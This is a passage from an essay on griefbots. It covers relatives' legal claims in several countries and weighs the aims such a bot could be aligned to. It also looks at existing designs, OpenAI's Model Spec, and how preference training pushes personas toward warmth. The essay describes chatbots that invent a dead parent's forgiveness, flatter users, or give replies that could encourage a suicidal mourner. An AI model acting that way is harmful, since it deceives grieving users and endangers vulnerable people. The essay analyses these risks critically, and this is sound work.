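In China, the sister can complain to the provider even though she has never used the griefbot. The provider has to process her complaint and reply, but it doesn't have to agree with her. She could also sue as one of her father's children, though she would have to show that a private chat had infringed his name, likeness or reputation. Her best chance is probably to ask the provider to delete her father's data. However, her brother is also a close relative with a legitimate interest in keeping the data, and Article 49 doesn't rank one relative's interest above another's.

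In California or New York she would probably lose quickly. Her father was an ordinary man, so the likeness laws don't protect him, and the companion-chatbot laws protect her brother as the user. If her father had been a well-known actor, the two children might each have inherited half of his rights. California lets heirs exercise those rights only if together they hold more than half, so neither child could authorise a commercial replica without the other. She would still have no obvious way to stop a private conversation.

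She has a better case in France. As an heir, she can ask the company to stop processing her father's data because he has died. Her brother, also an heir, can oppose this, and a court then has to decide. In Italy, she and her brother could each cite family reasons. In France, Italy and Denmark, she can have her own messages removed from the group chat even if he objects. The griefbot would still operate, but with fewer of her replies to draw on.

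Nearly all of this depends on a company providing the griefbot. If the son cancels his subscription and rebuilds it with an open model on his own laptop, his sister has no provider to complain to, and the household exemptions cover what he does with the messages. He might infringe copyright if he copied their father's letters, which both children may have inherited, but she would have little other legal recourse against him in any of these places.

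If the brother then posts a video in which the cloned voice wishes his followers a happy new year, his sister's legal position improves in China and Italy. In China, she could argue that he had used their father's likeness publicly without authorisation. In Italy, the household exemption would no longer protect him, and if the video also included their father's portrait, the 1941 law would let a judge decide between them. California's likeness law would still not help her, because their father's voice never had commercial value.

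## What should a griefbot be aligned to?

Even if a court rules that a griefbot may continue to exist, whoever builds or runs it must still decide how it should reply to "Do you forgive me?" They could prioritize the donor's stated wishes, the donor's likely answer, what the user wants now, what is good for the user in the longer term, or the truth about what the records support. There is a good argument for each target, but all of them fail badly in some cases.

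### The case for each target and the hardest case against it

People can check whether a griefbot follows the donor's instructions, which is the great practical advantage of this approach. Spitale and Germani compare such instructions to an advance directive, in which a patient states beforehand which treatments to accept. If a mother wrote that her griefbot may tell family stories but not discuss her divorce, her children and the provider can compare the chats with her instruction without guessing what she would have thought.

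But instructions cover very little. Most donors so far have left none, and even careful donors mostly specify which subjects the software may discuss. An instruction like "Be kind to my children" doesn't determine whether the software should answer yes or no. Instructions can also impose too much on other people, as Henry's did when he paid for twenty years of conversations that his children hadn't asked for. A donor has a much stronger claim over what others say in his name than over how his son spends his evenings.

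The donor's likely answer matters because a user who only wants a kind word could ask an ordinary chatbot. The daughter asks her father's griefbot because she wants his answer, and a yes means more to her if the griefbot could have said no. However, a griefbot can't easily convey in its reply that an answer is only probable. Suppose everything known about the father makes it 70% likely that he would have forgiven her. A griefbot that always gives the likelier answer will say yes every time, which hides the 30% chance that he wouldn't have. One that gives each answer in proportion to its probability will say no about three times in ten, and will match what he would have said only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for the first method. Neither tells her that he probably would have forgiven her, though the evidence supports only that.

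Even the 70% would be hard to justify. Spitale and Germani argue that dying may have changed how Christopher Pelkey saw the world, and that no data from before his death could include that experience. The daughter's father may also have come to see the quarrel differently in his last week without leaving a trace in his messages.

Forgiving is an act, like promising or apologising, and only he could perform it, so even a perfect prediction that he would have forgiven her cannot replace it. If he would certainly have forgiven her, that is a valuable fact about him, but a chatbot that tells her "I forgive you" falsely implies that he did.

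The argument for giving users what they want is that the grief is theirs and the conversation is private. Adults may reread only the affectionate letters from someone who has died, or pay a medium, and few people think a stranger should stop them. For some users, their own wishes are also the only guide available. Robert Scott uses companion apps to imitate three daughters he lost. Two of them left no words, so their characters can only be what he makes of them.

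But people often want incompatible things. Manning and colleagues quote a 23-year-old man who imagined growing fonder of his stepfather's griefbot over several months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become". Granting a wish can also defeat its purpose. The daughter wants her father to have forgiven her. If the software would offer forgiveness to anyone who hoped for it, its answer is no evidence that he forgave her, and she may well realize that.

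People who worry about dependence or false memories are already judging griefbots by the user's longer-term good. This is the natural standard for anything offered to mourners, and it still applies when they can't look after themselves. But a provider seldom knows what would help a particular person. One woman in Manning and colleagues' study found her conversation deeply meaningful but worried about her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after the death. She feared he could become addicted to looking for an answer, and thought none would ever be enough for him.

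Better evidence might show which users are like the sister and which are like the brother, but another objection would remain. If the software writes "You should see more of your friends, love" because the company has concluded that the daughter is isolated, the advice may be good, but the company is using her father's authority to manage her.

A griefbot that keeps to what the records support won't tell a daughter that her father forgave her when nobody knows whether he did. Her brother, who distrusts the idea of a griefbot, can check what it says against the same messages. But the records may give a poor picture of the father. If he texted about train times and showed his affection by driving across the country to mend a boiler, he will seem colder in his messages than he was. The griefbot could accurately tell his daughter that he never wrote that he was proud of her, and still mislead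 her about how he felt.

Requiring a griefbot to be truthful also doesn't determine which true things it should bring up. If a mother insulted her son in forty messages and praised his cooking in one, a griefbot could quote any of the forty-one accurately, so its makers need a reason besides accuracy to prefer one to another.

### The family and the provider

The claims of other relatives work better as limits than as a target. A brother can fairly insist that the griefbot not quote his messages or appear on social media, but it would be strange to make his wishes the standard for every reply in a conversation he isn't part of. These limits rule out some replies, and the griefbot chooses among the rest according to whichever target it follows.

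The provider's rules should also act as limits. A company may refuse to let its griefbots give medical advice or talk to children, whatever the donor and the user want. But a rule that looks like a limit can serve the company's interests. For example, "Always finish with a question" keeps people talking, though it sounds like a rule about style.

Many providers don't publicly list a crisis resource, the most obvious safeguard. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 63 of the 93 systems advertised comfort, healing or something close to treatment, and 40 of those 63 named no explicit crisis resource on their public pages. Some may have one inside the product, which the audit didn't cover.

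### Four messages under five targets

The targets are easiest to compare on particular messages. Here are four, all invented.

- The daughter asks her father's griefbot, "Do you forgive me?" He left no instructions and no word about the quarrel.
- A widow asks her husband's griefbot, "Should I sell the house?" He approved a griefbot for family stories and asked that it not advise her about money. In a 2015 email he wrote that they should never sell. She now struggles with the stairs.
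- At two in the morning, a widower writes "I want to be with you" to his wife's griefbot. She approved it and asked only that it be kind to him. He may be missing her, or he may be thinking of killing himself.
- A man asks his mother's griefbot, "Were you ever proud of me?" She belittled him all his life, her messages are full of contempt, and she told the provider not to soften her.

| Target | "Do you forgive me?" | "Should I sell the house?" | "I want to be with you" | "Were you ever proud of me?" |
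|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's stated wishes | No reply, since he approved no griefbot | It declines, because he ruled out advice about money | Something kind; her instruction doesn't mention danger | An unsoftened no |
| Donor's likely answer | A guess, with little behind it | "Never sell" | Alarm, and a plea to call someone | "No", probably with a new insult |
| User's present wants | "Of course I do, love" | Whichever answer she is leaning towards | Perhaps "I want that too" | "Always" |
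| User's longer-term good | Help in thinking about the quarrel, without a verdict in his name | Help in weighing it up with somebody living | It drops the role, asks whether he is thinking of suicide and helps him reach a person | No invented praise and no fresh abuse; an offer to talk about what she did to him |
| Truth about the records | "He left no word about the quarrel", with anything that bears on it | The 2015 email, with its date and a note that he didn't know about the stairs | She left no message about this, and he is talking to software | "Her messages to you contain no praise" |

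Three of the five targets don't determine whether the widow should sell the house. Spitale and Germani worry about people making life decisions "because my AI mom said so", and the widow's case shows why. The best-supported prediction of her husband's answer is "Never sell", which is bad advice now because he gave it when she could still climb the stairs. The chatbot could instead predict what he would say if he knew about her knees. He might then tell her to sell, but the software would be supplying most of the reasoning and presenting it in his voice.

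The possible targets differ least on what matters in replying to the widower's message. If his wife loved him, she would probably have tried to get him help, which would also serve his longer-term good. A truthful reply would also say that she isn't waiting for him, but a griefbot that said only that would leave him alone at two in the morning. Her instruction to be kind allows the griefbot to get him help but doesn't require it. Only his present wants might call for a reply that encourages him.

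An invented reply could do this by accident. In *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?*, Berreby (2025) describes asking a simulation of his father, who had been dead for twelve years, how his existence was. It replied that he was no longer limited by his body or by the Parkinson's disease of his later years. The reply was a curiosity to a journalist trying out the technology, but a sick or despairing person could take it as an invitation to die.

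The possible targets conflict most in the case of the cruel mother, whose son asks whether she was proud of him. A bot aligned to the truth about her records would say "Her messages to you contain no praise", which he probably knew. A bot aligned to her likely answer would say "No, you were always a disappointment" in the first person. Both replies rest on the same facts, but the second adds an insult she never wrote to the ones she did. Being in character doesn't make a reply honest. Her son's longer-term good rules out the insult, but it doesn't justify answering "Always", because he would be accepting pride from a woman who didn't exist.

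When the daughter asks about forgiveness, telling her the truth is compatible with her longer-term good, but neither calls for the yes she hoped for. Some users would still choose the truthful answer. If she has told the griefbot to say only what her father's messages support, what she wants matches the truth, at least until she changes her mind.

### What existing designs choose

Spitale and Germani propose a griefbot that is "archivistic rather than generative". The donor, the person it represents, must have chosen it while alive. It may draw only on material the donor provided for this purpose, and it may not simulate new memories or develop beyond the limits the donor set. The heirs control it, and any company involved is a custodian with duties like a trustee's. This design aligns the griefbot to both the donor's stated wishes and the truth about the records.

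Like any rule that requires recorded consent, it excludes most of the people griefbots have imitated so far. It also requires the permission of "every party implicated", which, read literally, would give a brother a veto. Letting heirs revise the griefbot fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, since a family could cut material from the archive until the donor would no longer recognise himself in it.

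Quoting the dead person's real words isn't always safe either. If the widower writes "I want to be with you" and the software searches his wife's old texts for the closest match, it might return "Come soon, I miss you", which she sent from a hotel in 2014. She did write those words, but if he is thinking of suicide, they could encourage him.

Kurzweil and Story, in *Chatbots of the dead*, start from the user's creative choices. They argue that a griefbot is an actor, which would allow many legitimate ways to play the part. Someone might make two griefbots of one grandfather, one with his sense of humour and another that talks about his war service and links to scans of the original documents. When it steps out of the role, a griefbot could ask a bereaved partner how well the portrayal fits her memories. It could also speak about the dead person and their papers as a museum curator would.

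This design follows what users want after some thought, and its breaks in character are meant to protect their longer-term good. It doesn't claim to deliver the dead person's own verdict, so an actor's "I forgive you" is a line in a play that the daughter helped to write. Kurzweil and Story answer fears about taking liberties with the dead by saying that these liberties are "ours to authorise". That works well when the daughter is the only person involved, but less well when her brother also has a say. Kurzweil and Story would still criticise an evasive, saccharine chatbot as they would a sentimental film biography. But they admit that good portrayals take a lot of work, and someone in the first month of mourning may have no energy for it. A scheduled break could also come twenty minutes after the widower needed it.

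The supervised clinical tool that Hatherley and colleagues describe is meant to serve the patient's longer-term good, which a therapist helps judge. The therapist can make the simulation less accurate where accuracy would interfere with treatment, for example by removing an abusive parent's insults. Kurzweil and Story suggest nearly the opposite for a similar patient. They would let the simulation portray an abusive parent "at their most rageful" during a therapy session, to help the patient deal with childhood trauma.

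Either might be right for the man whose mother was never proud of him, so "do what is good for him" doesn't determine how faithful the griefbot should be until somebody knows him well. That is a reason to involve a therapist, as this design requires, but most mourners don't have one. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that the software may give replies the patient didn't expect, which could help or unsettle him.

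Users of companion apps and general chatbots can mostly shape a character as they like, so the character is aligned to what they want at the time. This design costs little, needs no archive, and is the only one of these designs that would have been useful to Robert Scott. But users have no assurance that a reply has anything to do with the person who died, and the donor has no say. It also offers the least protection when a user is in distress, unless the company that trained the underlying model has provided some.

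### Putting the principles in order

No single target works for all four messages, so the obvious solution is to combine targets. A sensible order would be safety first, then the donor's limits, then honesty about sources, then the user's choice of style.

Such a list can work as a series of filters. From all possible replies, the griefbot discards those that are dangerous, then those on subjects the donor ruled out, then those that present inventions as records, and it chooses among the rest according to the user's taste. The order of the filters matters only when no reply passes all of them and the griefbot has to relax one. Otherwise, the same replies remain whichever filter comes first.

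That happens less often than the disagreements in the table suggest. A plain statement made outside the role, such as "He left no word about this", will pass nearly every filter. But sometimes even a refusal does harm, and every order gives a bad result in at least one case.

| Order | A case it handles badly | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, donor's limits, honesty, user's style | A daughter asks whether she has a half-sister. Her father's letters show that she does, and he forbade the subject | "I can't discuss that" gives the secret away, so the griefbot has to deny it and lie |
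| Safety, honesty, donor's limits, user's style | A daughter asks whether her mother ever regretted having her. A diary that her mother wanted kept private contains one such line, from a terrible night in 1989 | The griefbot quotes it |
| Safety, user's choices, honesty, donor's limits | A son has the griefbot announce that his mother wanted him to have the house, and plays it to his sister | She hears an invention as their mother's wish |
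| Donor's wishes, safety, honesty, user's style | A husband ordered his griefbot never to leave the role. His widow writes that she has taken pills | It goes on talking as her husband |
| User's longer-term good, then everything else | A company decides that a housebound widow of 85 talks to her husband's griefbot too much | It cuts her off from her main company, on weak evidence |

The first order seems the best of these. Its worst result is a lie that protects a secret, and a provider can often avoid that lie by doing what government agencies do when they refuse to confirm or deny something, which is to give the same answer whether or not there is anything to hide. Every griefbot could decline questions about unknown relatives in identical words, so that a refusal reveals nothing. However, many people with no hidden half-sister would then get an irritating non-answer to a harmless question.

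Putting safety first also has a drawback, because the software has to guess who is in danger. If an unnecessary question about suicide does one unit of harm and a missed warning does a thousand, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above roughly one in a thousand. These numbers are made up, but with any plausible ones the griefbot should ask the widower. The case for asking is less clear for a woman of 82 who writes "I want to be with you" every night before bed, as other people say a prayer. After the tenth crisis message, she may stop telling the griefbot, or anybody else, what she feels. A better design might ask her properly once, remember the answer, and ask again if her words or habits change.

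The first order also leaves a gap wherever the donor set no limits. If the father left no instructions, the second filter removes nothing, and the daughter may do whatever honesty and safety allow. People who think the dead must have agreed to be imitated at all would check for that consent first, and her father's griefbot would fail the check and never reply to anyone.

### Who sets the target in practice

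Few people deliberately choose what a griefbot is aligned to, but their smaller decisions shape it. For example, a relative deletes quarrels from an archive before uploading it, a provider writes a page of instructions, and a user tells the griefbot that Dad would never have put it like that. The company that trained the underlying language model has usually made its own choices before any of them began.

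OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates those choices. Its aims include helping users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. It acknowledges that these aims can conflict and has models follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the chain consists of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A griefbot company that builds on OpenAI's models is a developer, and the daughter is a user. Her father has no place in the chain, so his wishes count only if the griefbot company or his daughter includes them in the instructions.

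OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, gives the developer's instructions priority when they conflict with the user's. Its example is a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give a pupil hints instead of the full solution. A griefbot company could use the same rule to stop its model from inventing a dead father's forgiveness, however hard his daughter pleads, or to make the model end every message with a question. If she goes straight to ChatGPT and describes her father, no griefbot company's instructions override hers, and she has much more control over the character.

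Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote OpenAI's 2023 usage policy on imitating real people. It required any chatbot that simulated another person, except a historical public figure, either to have that person's explicit consent or to carry a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". A labelled griefbot could therefore comply without any sign that the donor had agreed.

The rules on honesty, flattery and self-harm don't all have the same force. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reviews the February 2025 version. "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules, which a user could set aside, for example by asking for fiction. "Do not encourage self-harm" was a rule that users couldn't waive. So a user could have a simulated father who always forgives her, but the widower couldn't have a simulated wife who encourages him to join her in death. This resembles the third order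 in the table, which puts safety first, then the choices of developers and users, and treats honesty as a default that they can switch off.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and expands the guidance on appropriate relationships with teenagers. "Do you forgive me?" arguably rests on the unsupported premise that somebody is there to forgive. A model could point this out every time, or it could assume that a user who set up the role-play already knows. The second approach avoids interrupting the role-play, but it gives less protection to a user who has half forgotten that it is fiction.

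Published rules are also only aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company is still adjusting its systems. A rule against encouraging self-harm therefore does not guarantee that a griefbot will recognise "I want to be with you" as a warning.

### How training can override the instructions

A griefbot company might instruct a model, "You are Frank, a gruff man who holds grudges. Never say you forgive anyone unless the records show it." When a user asks whether Frank forgives them, the model may still answer, "Of course I do, love". Sometimes a model departs from the company's instructions because its developer trained it to put other rules first, as it should if the instructions forbid Frank to mention a crisis line. More often, the departure is probably an unintended side effect of training.

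Developers first train a language model to continue text, and then commonly adjust it so that it produces more of the replies that people rated highly. They also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this second stage, the result for a warm reply and a cold one is:

odds of warm against cold afterwards = odds before × e^(*d*/*β*)

Here *d* is how much higher the warm reply scores, and *β* is the strength of the penalty for changing. Suppose that before the adjustment, the description of Frank makes a cold reply four times as likely as a warm one. If the warm reply scores two points higher and *β* is 1, the training multiplies its odds by about 7.4. The warm reply is now nearly twice as likely as the cold one (7.4 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.85), so Frank forgives his daughter about 65% of the time. The description still lowers the chance that he forgives her,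 but not enough to make the cold reply more likely. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and a strongly worded description may shift the odds much further.

The raters were mostly judging a helpful assistant, and nobody asked them what a resentful father in a particular family would say. As one would expect from this, the experiments on simulating living people found that models were too enthusiastic and too ready to give socially desirable answers. Fine-tuning on Frank's own messages can make the model more likely to answer as he would, but it may also weaken the training that makes it stop playing a role when somebody is in danger. A provider therefore has to test whether Frank's griefbot can withhold forgiveness and whether it drops the role for a user who may be suicidal.

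It would also have to repeat both tests whenever the model changes. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that tone or style may shift even when a new model keeps the context a user has given it.
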